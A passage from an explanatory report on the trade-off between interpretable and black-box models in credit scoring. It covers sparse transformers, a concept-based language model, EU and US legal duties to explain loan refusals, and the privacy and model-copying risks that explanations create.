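The first two rows suggest that additive models are now well behind the best methods. Adding the two gaps would give only a crude estimate of how far, because Elo ratings depend on which methods are compared.

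*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small datasets. That may hold for ordinary networks, but foundation models also do well on small datasets. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that one version of its foundation model came first on both the 36 smallest *TabArena* datasets and the full set.

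All these figures are averages, and the additive model was the best method on one of the 2025 datasets. A lender can't tell from an average whether its own data are an exception.

The additive models in these comparisons may also be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the graphs for pairs of features often have contours too irregular for an expert to check against what is known about the subject. He replaces each graph with a single smooth hill. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs. Making the graphs readable therefore seems to reduce accuracy a little further on these datasets.

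### Removing most of a network's connections

Additive models cannot write text, so researchers who want a readable language model have to change how they build the network. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models in which most weights were zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

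The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task when they held everything else at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well. Deleting a circuit's few parts from the full model also badly damaged performance on the task, which is good evidence that the model relied on them.

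One circuit closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. An early layer detects a quotation mark and whether it is single or double. A later attention layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections, few enough to draw in full.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over the text so far. Because a long list dilutes this average, the researchers predicted that the model would close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The explanation passed a demanding test of faithfulness by predicting a mistake that nobody had yet seen.

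Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. In a network of fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions, but the team found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect that sparse models will probably never match the most capable dense ones.

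They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In an early test, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a way to translate between their activations at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other type. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike the weights of dense models.

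### A language model with named concepts

Madsen and colleagues took a different approach with Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion weights. They work for Guide Labs, which offers the model through its own product and so has a commercial interest in showing that making a model readable does little harm to its performance.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 blank tokens and fills them in over many steps, in any order. Like other language models, it produces a list of numbers, h, from which its last layer calculates a score for each possible token. The difference is that a concept module first splits h into three parts:

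h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of patterns for 33,732 named concepts. The second, u, is a weighted sum of 101,196 patterns that the model learns for itself, with no names assigned in advance. The third, ε, is whatever the first two leave out. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed patterns contribute to each token.

Since the last layer only multiplies and adds, each part's contribution to a token's score is exact. Suppose "refuse" scores 9, with 3 points from named concepts such as late payments and debt, 5 from unnamed patterns and 1 from the remainder. Madsen and colleagues measure how much goes through the concept module with

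(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

Here that share is 8/9, or 0.89, although only a third of the score comes from named concepts. Steerling-8B averaged 0.876, which leaves about 12% for the remainder. The average doesn't show how much of the other 88% came from named concepts.

Because ε is whatever the other two parts leave over, the three parts always add up to h, so the split alone doesn't force the model to use concepts. Training encourages it to, partly by removing ε at random. The team tried removing ε altogether in a smaller test model, but put it back because the model's abilities fell too much. This is direct evidence that a stricter form of readability can make a model less capable.

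The module also doesn't explain how the network decided that a concept was present, because an ordinary transformer makes that decision. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. They acknowledge that a named concept could carry hidden information, a problem called leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found in image models. For example, a concept called "unstable income" might partly encode an applicant's nationality.

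### Whether the cost grows with scale

To measure the cost of the concept module, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model, standard and diffusion, with and without it. For each of the four designs, they chose four computing budgets and trained four to six sizes of model on each budget, giving smaller models more text so that the total computation stayed about the same. They estimated the lowest loss (roughly the logarithm of perplexity) that each budget could achieve, and fitted a curve:

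lowest loss = a × C^α

A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as the amount of computation, C, grows. Adding the module changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 for the standard models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for the diffusion models. The team concludes that the module worsens performance by a small, fixed amount, regardless of scale.

The readable models' curves are steeper because the module handicaps small models more than large ones. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the module accounts for about 89% of the smallest model's weights but only 4% of Steerling-8B's. The steeper curves therefore don't mean that readable models will eventually overtake the others.

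The direct comparison also covers a limited range. The paper describes its tests as spanning three orders of magnitude of computation, but the largest test used only about 17 times as much as the smallest for models without the module, and 31 times as much for models with it. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these tests, and the team did not train a version of it without the module. They predicted from the small models that its loss would be 2.61. It was 2.72, which makes its perplexity about 12% higher than predicted. This suggests that the module's performance penalty didn't suddenly soar at the larger scale, but it can't show how well the same model would have performed without the module.

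For that, the paper compares Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the average benchmark scores, with a different set of tests in each column:

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
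| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of the other six models. Madsen and colleagues describe this as within approximately 10% and consider it competitive given the difference in computation. After instruction training, Steerling-8B scored about 26% below the average of the five models with scores, and 21 points below LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model.

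The whole gap shouldn't be attributed to the concept module, because the other models had more computation and different training data. Madsen and colleagues also trace some of Steerling-8B's early weaknesses to too little mathematics and code and to a training schedule that hid too much of the text. For the same reasons, the comparison can't show that the module reduces performance only slightly. All the models in the table are also small and well behind the best models of late 2026.

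The team also reports that larger models were more readable by four measures of its own. For example, the words that each named concept made more likely matched the concept's name better in larger models. Another language model judged this match and gave Steerling-8B a score of 3.77 out of 5. These results are encouraging, but none of the four measures tests whether a person can use the concepts to predict what the model will do.

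### Costs other than accuracy

A readable model can match a black box in accuracy but take more work to build. To train Steerling-8B, Guide Labs needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of text, far too many for people to write. It had language models suggest hundreds of millions of tags, merged them into a list of concepts, and trained another model to apply them. In a small test, people rated the resulting concept names a better fit to the evidence than names written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5).

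A sparse transformer that needs 100 times as much computation as an ordinary one would be too expensive for most uses, even if it were just as accurate. For additive models, the difference is small and partly in their favour. In *TabArena*, the tuned explainable boosting machine took about three times as long to train as LightGBM but made predictions in less than a tenth of the time.

Readable models can also take longer to develop. Experts may need several rounds to find good features for a simple model, while a foundation model can make predictions immediately from the raw table. Crook and colleagues therefore think developers should consider their time and budget, the difficulty of the task, and the harm a mistake could do. Understanding a finished model takes time too. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied closely, and those were among the simplest.

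### What would settle the matter

For language models, the missing experiment is to train two frontier-scale models, one readable and one not, on the same data with the same amount of computation. Researchers should compare them on difficult tasks as well as on loss, and report how much of each output comes from named concepts alone. They should also test whether people who see those concepts can predict the readable model's behaviour. Ideally, someone other than the company selling the readable model would run the tests.

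If the readable model performed just as well, that would refute the claim that those tasks require a trade-off between readability and performance. Worse performance would count only against that design, because a better one might still succeed.

A lender can run this experiment itself by training an additive model and a black box on its older loans, testing both on more recent ones, and looking at the applicants they disagree about. It should also retrain each model several times, because a performance gap no larger than the difference between two training runs of the same black box would be a poor reason to give up a model that people can read.

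## What the law requires and whether current methods meet it

In both the European Union and the United States, the law usually requires a lender that refuses someone a loan to explain why. The requirements differ in when they apply, who must give the explanation and what it must contain, so a method that satisfies one may fail another.

### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Article 22 permits these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

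Lenders often buy their scores from another company, and for years it was unclear which of the two had to provide this information. In one case, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions. If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would not have owed her an explanation, and the lender could not have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

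The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself a decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The ruling doesn't settle what happens when the score matters less, for example when loan officers overrule it a third of the time.

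The German law at issue in the case also required that the data used for a score be demonstrably relevant to the prediction and not consist only of addresses. A model with thirty inputs would comply with the wording of the address rule even if nearly all its predictions depended on the address, so an authority would have to test the model to find out whether it also met the rule's purpose.

### The phone contract

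The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. The agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. It also gave her a score, which indicated that her credit was very good.

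An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR by not explaining the score properly. The agency gave her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had already done enough. CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the court listed what she should receive:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
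- the value the agency gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

To let her check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated using the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The first four items for Model B would fit in a short letter: her two marks, the formula 10 + 25L + 25H, the 25 points for each mark, and the amount of debt that counts as high. A neural network's formula could contain billions of numbers.

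The Austrian court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, and it had to let her see which of her personal data the agency had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, but the complexity of a system did not excuse an agency from explaining it.

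The judges reasoned that someone who faces an automated decision has the right to give her point of view and contest it, and that she can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Sending her the algorithm isn't enough, because a refused applicant who received all of a neural network's weights would still not know what to dispute.

The judges said that an Austrian court "could" find a simpler explanation sufficient for a credit profile like CK's, if it told her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. But the judges also required the agency to make clear which data it had used. If the lender told our refused applicant only that she would have got the loan without the late payment, she would not learn that it had also used her debt.

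The word "actually" may matter most. The agency showed CK a score that supported approval, but the refusal was based on an assessment that didn't. The judges held that if there were two different results, the agency had to explain why they differed. A lender therefore can't use one procedure to make its decisions and describe another, even if the description is clear.

### Claims of trade secrecy

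Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could not say more without revealing a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A company's weights and formulas could well qualify.

The CJEU accepted that trade secrets deserve protection but did not let the company decide what to withhold. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant should see. An Austrian law that generally denied access where it would endanger a trade secret was incompatible with this requirement, because a country can't decide the outcome of every case in advance.

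An Austrian court applied the new rule within three months. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that a credit agency denied making any automated decisions about the complainant. But it emerged during the proceedings that the agency had sent companies scores for that person in 2016 and 2018. The agency claimed trade secrecy without specifying which information was secret, and ignored repeated requests to submit the material to the court. On 28 May 2025, more than six years after the December 2018 complaint, the court gave it four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

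This procedure could also help with checking explanations. An authority with access to the model could run it on altered files, which the applicant can't do. To do this well, the authority would need technical staff and some assurance that the company had submitted the model it really used. The applicant would still have to rely on the authority's word for anything it kept secret.

### Comparing the duties in EU law

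Two newer EU laws also require explanations. One of them, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on credit agreements for consumers* (2023), covers consumer loans. EU countries had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Article 18(8), as reproduced on the legal website Lawplayer, lets a borrower ask for human intervention, including a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of how the lender assessed her. She can also give her view and request a review of the decision.

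The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has two relevant articles. Article 13 sets out what the organisation that develops an AI system (the provider) must do for the organisation that uses it (the deployer). Article 86 gives a right to the person affected. Both articles apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

| Provision | When it applies | Who explains to whom | What the explanation covers |
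|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision significantly affects someone | The organisation responsible for the data, to the person | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | The lender, to the borrower | The assessment, including its logic and risks |
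| AI Act, Article 13 | A provider supplies a high-risk system | The provider, to the deployer | How to interpret the output and use it appropriately |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the person considers the effect harmful | The deployer, to the person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The rights apply under different conditions, which matters once a loan officer is involved. Suppose our lender's officer sees Model A's score but weighs it against other evidence and often departs from it. The decision is then probably not "solely" automated, so the applicant may have no right under Article 15(1)(h). But the assessment still involves automated processing, which is enough for the Consumer Credit Directive. The decision is also partly based on the model's output, which is arguably enough for Article 86.

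The law is harder to apply to Buijsman's proposed arrangement, in which Model A would approve everyone with a low score and send the rest to an officer who would not see the score. The lender could argue that it did not base any refusal on the model, so neither the GDPR right nor Article 86 applied. An applicant might reply that the model had decided who got a loan immediately and who had to be examined first, which could itself be a significant effect. Her simplest argument would rest on the directive, because the lender did use automated processing to assess her.

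The directive would probably not have helped CK, since she wanted a phone contract, not a loan. Each country also has to pass its own law to implement the directive, and where one has not, a borrower generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private lender.

Article 86 applies only if EU law doesn't already provide the same right elsewhere. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the explanation must cover "the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision taken". A lender could perhaps comply by writing to an applicant that Model A gave her a score of 60, that the lender refuses anyone who scores 30 or more, and that her score was high because she had both a late payment and high debt. The lender could write this without explaining how the network or formula produced the score.

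The consumer organisation BEUC wants the right to go further, arguing in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The judges found this purpose in the GDPR, and a court could also read it into Article 86. Austria's social affairs ministry has commissioned guidance for companies that receive requests for explanations, the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025).

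### What the EU postponed in July 2026

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, lawmakers postponed part of it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Article 13 is in Section 2, so developers of credit-scoring systems don't have to comply with it yet.

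Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amendment doesn't change its text or its date, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It is less clear whether anyone can use it yet. The article covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but the rule that makes those systems high-risk, Article 6, is in the postponed Section 1. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that lawmakers named the sections they wanted to postpone and did not include Article 86. She could add that a lender doesn't need a technical standard to tell her the main elements of its decision.

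Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Read literally, this could exempt a lender's existing model from Article 86 for as long as the lender doesn't significantly change its design. Someone would have to decide whether retraining the model on newer loans counts as a significant change. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

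Another part of the amendment makes it easier to test for discrimination. A lender that wants to know whether its model treats ethnic groups differently may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR normally restricts. The new Article 4a allows providers and deployers to process such data if this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, and if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. The article does not require lenders to look for bias, so a lender that would rather not know whether its model discriminates can avoid this test.

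### Specific reasons in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long required lenders to give refused applicants the specific reasons for the refusal, whether a person or a model made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires these to be the principal reasons, and a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

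Regulation B is in some ways less demanding than EU law. Its official commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too long or too short. But the reasons must be factors the scoring system actually used, and the lender can't leave out a principal one, even if the letter seems plausible without it.

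The commentary describes two ways to find the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

Suppose the lender uses Model B, and 20% of applicants have a late payment while 60% have high debt. The average applicant gets 0.2 × 25 = 5 points for late payments and 0.6 × 25 = 15 for debt. The refused applicant has 25 for each, so she is 20 points above average for the late payment and 10 above for debt, which makes the late payment the main reason. Model B approves only applicants with neither mark. Compared with them, she is 25 points higher on both factors, so the two reasons tie.

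These are attributions with two different baselines. For a model that adds up separate points for each factor, the comparison with all applicants gives the same numbers as SHAP with the average output as its baseline. So American law already accepts a method of this kind and lets the lender choose the baseline. The choice hardly matters when there are two factors, because the letter can mention both, but when there are thirty it may determine which four the letter mentions.

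The commentary's method fits Model A less well, because the 30 points for the combination belong to neither factor alone. SHAP can divide those points between the factors. The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the original methods, but that similarity is hard to show when the original methods don't apply to the model.

In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published two circulars about AI and this duty. The first stated that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex to understand. The second warned lenders against picking the closest reason from a sample form if it was not the real one. The Bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circulars only explained the law, so withdrawing them did not change it. Neither the act nor Regulation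 B has an exception for complex models, and applicants can still sue lenders that break the rules.

States can add duties of their own. Colorado's SB 26-189, a law on automated decisions, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Canada addresses explainability through bank supervision. Guideline E-23, from the country's banking regulator, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers the risks of all the models a bank uses, including AI. Under the guideline, a bank should consider explainability, among other factors, when managing those risks. The bank answers to the regulator, so the guideline doesn't itself give customers a right to reasons when the bank refuses them.

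### Whether the methods are good enough

A readable model makes most of these duties easy to meet. With Model B, the lender can tell the applicant which two facts the model used, how many points each added, and what would have changed the result. Model B's formula has only three numbers, so the objection to sending a complex formula hardly applies, provided the lender explains it in words.

For a black box, different methods suit different legal duties. SHAP suits the American duty, which requires lenders to give the main factors but not to say what would have happened without them. SHAP doesn't answer the European question about changes in the data well, because it gives the refused applicant the same attributions under Models A and B. The two models follow different procedures, so identical attributions can't fully describe the procedure "actually applied" in both cases.

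A counterfactual has the opposite strengths. Suppose an applicant scores 31, with 20 points from a bankruptcy, 2 from a recent move and 9 from minor factors. Removing the move may be the smallest change that gets her below 30. The lender could truthfully tell her this, and it might satisfy a European court. But an American letter that gave the move as the only reason would leave out the principal reason, the bankruptcy. Even in Europe, she could object that the lender had chosen the least revealing change. A fuller answer would show the effect of changing each important fact, which the lender can calculate by rerunning the model.

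LIME raises a different legal problem. If its linear model poorly approximates the lender's model for inputs close to the applicant's, the lender would be describing a procedure it never applied to her. A lender that used LIME would at least have to measure the fit for each applicant and have another way to explain the decision when the fit was poor.

In a 2024 study of European law, Fresz and colleagues similarly found that different laws require explanations with different properties, and that current methods don't fully meet these requirements, especially those for correctness and for showing how much confidence an explanation deserves.

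Legal requirements are hardest to meet with language models. A lender's language model may refuse an applicant after processing a file of several thousand words, and no current method reliably shows why. A refusal letter based on the model's written reasoning could break American law if either the reasoning or the letter left out a principal reason for the refusal. Even if an attribution graph worked on such a long file, it would not be a suitable explanation for the applicant, because EU judges have already rejected detailed accounts of every step as too hard to understand.

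Even a counterfactual needs more care with a language model, because the same file can produce different decisions on different runs. Suppose the lender runs the applicant's file 20 times and the model refuses her in 16 of them. The lender then removes the debt from the file and runs it another 20 times, and the model refuses her in three. The lender can say that removing the debt cut the refusal rate from 80% to 15%, but not that she would have got the loan without the debt. She may also reasonably ask why chance should play any part in the decision.

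The lender also cannot easily say which personal data the model used, because the model processed the whole file, including her name and address, whether or not they affected the decision. If the lender removed both before the model read the file, it could truthfully say that the model had not received them, although other details, such as her bank branch, might still reveal where she lives.

A good reply to much of this criticism is that the law has never required a full account of how a model works. The judges in CK's case wanted a short explanation that she could understand and use. The AI Act requires the main elements of a decision, and Regulation B requires the principal reasons. A lender can provide all of these without tracing a network's internal steps. On this view, research showing that SHAP or a chain of thought misses part of the calculation is correct but has little to do with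 a lender's legal duties. Górski's argument that the applicant needs a justification takes this view further.

The reply is right about completeness but less convincing about accuracy, because a short explanation can be false, and both EU and American law require the reasons to be the real ones. A lender with a black box seems most likely to comply if it makes narrow statements that it has checked by running the model, such as the score the applicant would have received without her debt. It would also need to describe plainly the data it used and the limit it applied. This takes more work than generating a SHAP chart, but existing methods can do it for an ordinary credit model. If the model is a language model that reads whole files, the lender probably could not identify even the main reasons with confidence.

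### Rulings and standards that would settle the matter

The EU's judges have not yet had to decide whether an approximate explanation can describe the procedure "actually applied". The question would arise if a lender used a black-box model and gave the applicant a LIME or SHAP explanation, and an expert showed that the explanation mispredicted the model's behaviour. The court would have to decide how accurate an explanation must be and who has to prove its accuracy. It could also decide whether a single counterfactual is enough, or whether the applicant is entitled to know the effect of every important fact.

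Two other questions are whether Article 86 already covers credit scoring and whether a lender can avoid it by keeping an old model. Rulings on these would do little to help applicants unless they came before December 2027. A further case could clarify how free a loan officer must be to depart from a score before the decision no longer counts as automated. Evidence would be easy to collect, because a lender's records show how often its officers overrule the model.

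*Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A technical standard could help put this into practice by requiring an independent assessor to test how well the provider's explanations predict the system's decisions on altered files. The standard would have to set a maximum error rate, which might be higher for an officer who can examine the file herself than for a lender that refuses people automatically.

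In the United States, a court could compare a lender's stated reasons with what its model does. If the lender's letter gave a late payment as the principal reason, the applicant's expert would ask for the model, change each factor in turn, and see which had the largest effect. For Model A, removing either the late payment or the debt lowers the score by 40 points, so the expert would find that the two mattered equally. A letter that mentioned only one of them would be hard to defend.

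## What developers must weigh when they build an explanation

The lender's developer needs explanations that comply with the law and make sense to loan officers, without revealing more than is safe for the lender. Developers seem to have little help with this. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Of the respondents, 70.6% had used feature attribution, the family that includes SHAP and LIME, and together they named 16 different attribution techniques. Just over half had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it. Asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

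Most respondents still found the methods helpful, but people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer. The group was also so small that each person accounts for about three percentage points. Only three people (8.8%) named regulatory compliance as a goal. This low number may reflect who answered, because people in finance describe their work very differently.

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals, mostly in Europe. The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system had to meet before anyone discussed its other merits. Whether colleagues then used the system depended on whether they could understand it. One participant had shown SHAP plots to a bank's business team, who were used to regression coefficients and could not follow the plots. The participant eventually sorted the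 features by hand into those that raised the score, those that lowered it and those with a more complicated effect.

In interviews for *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025), eight lawyers and engineers who work on the EU's AI Act complained that it gives little technical guidance. Some expected companies to produce superficial explanations just to comply. For language software, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 of 15 interviewees considered their current explanation methods insufficient. All 15 used SHAP, LIME or both.

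Leaving outputs unexplained also creates work for users. For *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025), Shah, Hussein and colleagues interviewed ten engineers in regulated industries about AI tools that turn written requirements into design diagrams. One tool had left out interactions between a car's braking system and its central controller without flagging the omission. Because the tools didn't explain their output, engineers had to check the diagrams by hand, which sometimes took weeks. Three of the ten had stopped using such tools.

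### Copying a model through its explanations

A competitor could copy the lender's model by submitting invented applications, recording the scores and training its own model to match them. Explanations make this easier. Suppose the lender uses Model B and tells an applicant that her score of 60 consists of a starting value of 10 plus 25 points for each of her two marks. A competitor who knew that the model only adds up points would then have the whole formula. Otherwise, it would need a second letter, from someone with only one mark, to rule out Model A.

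In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied the same problem with gradients. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, and its gradient is the list of weights. They copied a one-layer network that reads handwritten digits from a single gradient, where scores alone would have taken 784 queries, one for each pixel. For a more complicated digit reader, a copy with 95% accuracy took 10 gradients, or 1,000 queries without gradients. For two much larger networks that classify photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Using SmoothGrad instead of plain gradients gave almost no protection against copying.

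They also proved that an outsider can recover certain networks with one hidden layer. Such a network behaves like a linear model until a change in the input switches a hidden unit on or off, which makes the gradient jump. The attacker takes two inputs with different gradients and keeps halving the distance between them until only one switch separates them. The difference between the two gradients then gives that unit's weights, apart from their sign, which a second step recovers. The attack takes roughly h log h queries for h hidden units, however many inputs the network has. An attacker may not need realistic inputs. *Cutpurse* (2026) describes an earlier method that uses gradients to train a generator of artificial queries.

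Counterfactuals can expose decision trees, even though trees have no useful gradients. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes an attack that starts in the middle of the range of possible inputs. Suppose income and debt both run from 0 to 1, and the attacker asks about an applicant at 0.5 on each. If the nearest applicant with a different decision has debt of 0.4, the model must have a dividing line there. The attacker splits the range at that line, asks about the middle of each part, and continues until every part contains only one decision. The resulting copy makes the same decision as the original for every possible applicant, even if the original combines many trees.

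In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the number of dividing lines on each feature, so ten features with 20 lines each could require about 10 trillion queries. The attacker also needs the exact nearest counterfactual within any range it chooses, and no refusal letter provides that. But an honest applicant also learns more from a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest, so the lender can't strengthen the explanation for her without helping the attacker.

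An approximate copy of a model takes far less work than an exact one. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, an attacker used counterfactuals to build a copy that agreed with a model of people's incomes about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. In another, 100 queries with LIME or SHAP were enough to imitate a simple medical model closely. Oksuz and colleagues warn that many of these studies also changed the attacker's other tools, so the attacks' success can't be attributed to the explanations alone.

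In one test, adding noise to explanations as a defence changed the accuracy of the attacker's copy by less than a percentage point. Noise designed to give a formal privacy guarantee worked better on counterfactuals, but made them somewhat less useful. Limiting queries slows an attacker, but an attack that needs few queries can look like ordinary use, and the attacker can spread it over several accounts.

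A simpler protection is for the lender to explain only real applications from people whose identity it has checked. That would conflict with the proposal by Freiesleben and colleagues to let applicants query the model themselves. As a compromise, the lender could let each applicant test a fixed number of changes to her own file, but someone with a complicated file might run out of tests before finding the error.

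### What explanations can disclose about people

Explanations can also reveal whose records were in the training data. If a lender trained its model on past borrowers, an outsider might learn that a neighbour had once borrowed there.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested an attack based on how training works. Training tends to push the boundary between decisions away from the training examples. Near one of those examples, small changes to the input therefore have little effect, and the gradients are small. The attacker takes the attributions for a person's record, calculates

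variance = Σ (attribution − average attribution)²

and guesses that the person was in the training data if the result is below some threshold. Attributions of 1, 2 and 3 have a variance of 2, while −10, 2 and 14 have a variance of 288. The first record is the more likely member.

The attack worked on shopping records with 600 features and hospital records with 6,170. It did no better than guessing on two datasets with at most 127 features, including one about income. The models it worked on had memorised much of their training data. The shopping model was right about every training record but only 75% of new ones, whereas the income model was right about 85% of both. Most credit models are more like the income model, so a developer who avoids memorisation removes much of the danger. Shokri and colleagues also found no sign that explanations helped an attacker who already knew the model's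 error on each record.

An attacker can use the distance between an applicant and a counterfactual to infer whether the applicant was in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack on home-equity loan data that identified 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Several similar attacks on other data performed close to guessing.

The applicant's own data may be at greater risk. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP attribution is its weight times the difference between her value and the baseline. Suppose each £1,000 of debt adds half a point and the baseline is £10,000. Someone who knows both figures and sees a chart attributing 10 points to her debt can work out that she owes £30,000, even if the chart doesn't show the amount. With more complicated models, attackers can recover values only approximately, but researchers have done this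 on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. In other experiments, attackers inferred race or sex from explanations of models that took neither as an input.

These leaks need different remedies. Differentially private training limits how much any one record can affect the model, which protects past borrowers but can noticeably reduce the quality of both predictions and explanations. It doesn't protect the new applicant, because her file was never in the training data. To protect her, the lender has to restrict who can open each explanation and delete it when it is no longer needed.

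The explanation method that is safest from attack may also be the least faithful to the model. Shokri and colleagues found that SmoothGrad resisted their attack. They attribute this to its use of unrealistic inputs, which can also make its explanations less accurate. Other methods explain a decision by showing the training examples that most influenced it. A lender shouldn't explain a refusal this way, because the applicant would see other borrowers' files. By querying one of these example-based methods repeatedly, Shokri and colleagues recovered almost all of the training data for some models, and people from minorities were at particular risk.

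### Gaming the rule

If the lender published Model B, an applicant with high debt and no late payments would know that only the debt was keeping them from getting a loan. They could pay it off, as the lender wants, or move it into a relative's name for a week.

Suppose 360 applicants really have neither mark and 10% of them will default. Another 40 have hidden their debts, and 35% of them will default. The model gives everyone in both groups a score of 10. The lender can expect 36 defaults from the first group and 14 from the second, so 12.5% of these borrowers will default instead of 10%. If the lender responds by charging everyone more or lowering its limit, the honest applicants will be worse off because others hid their debts.

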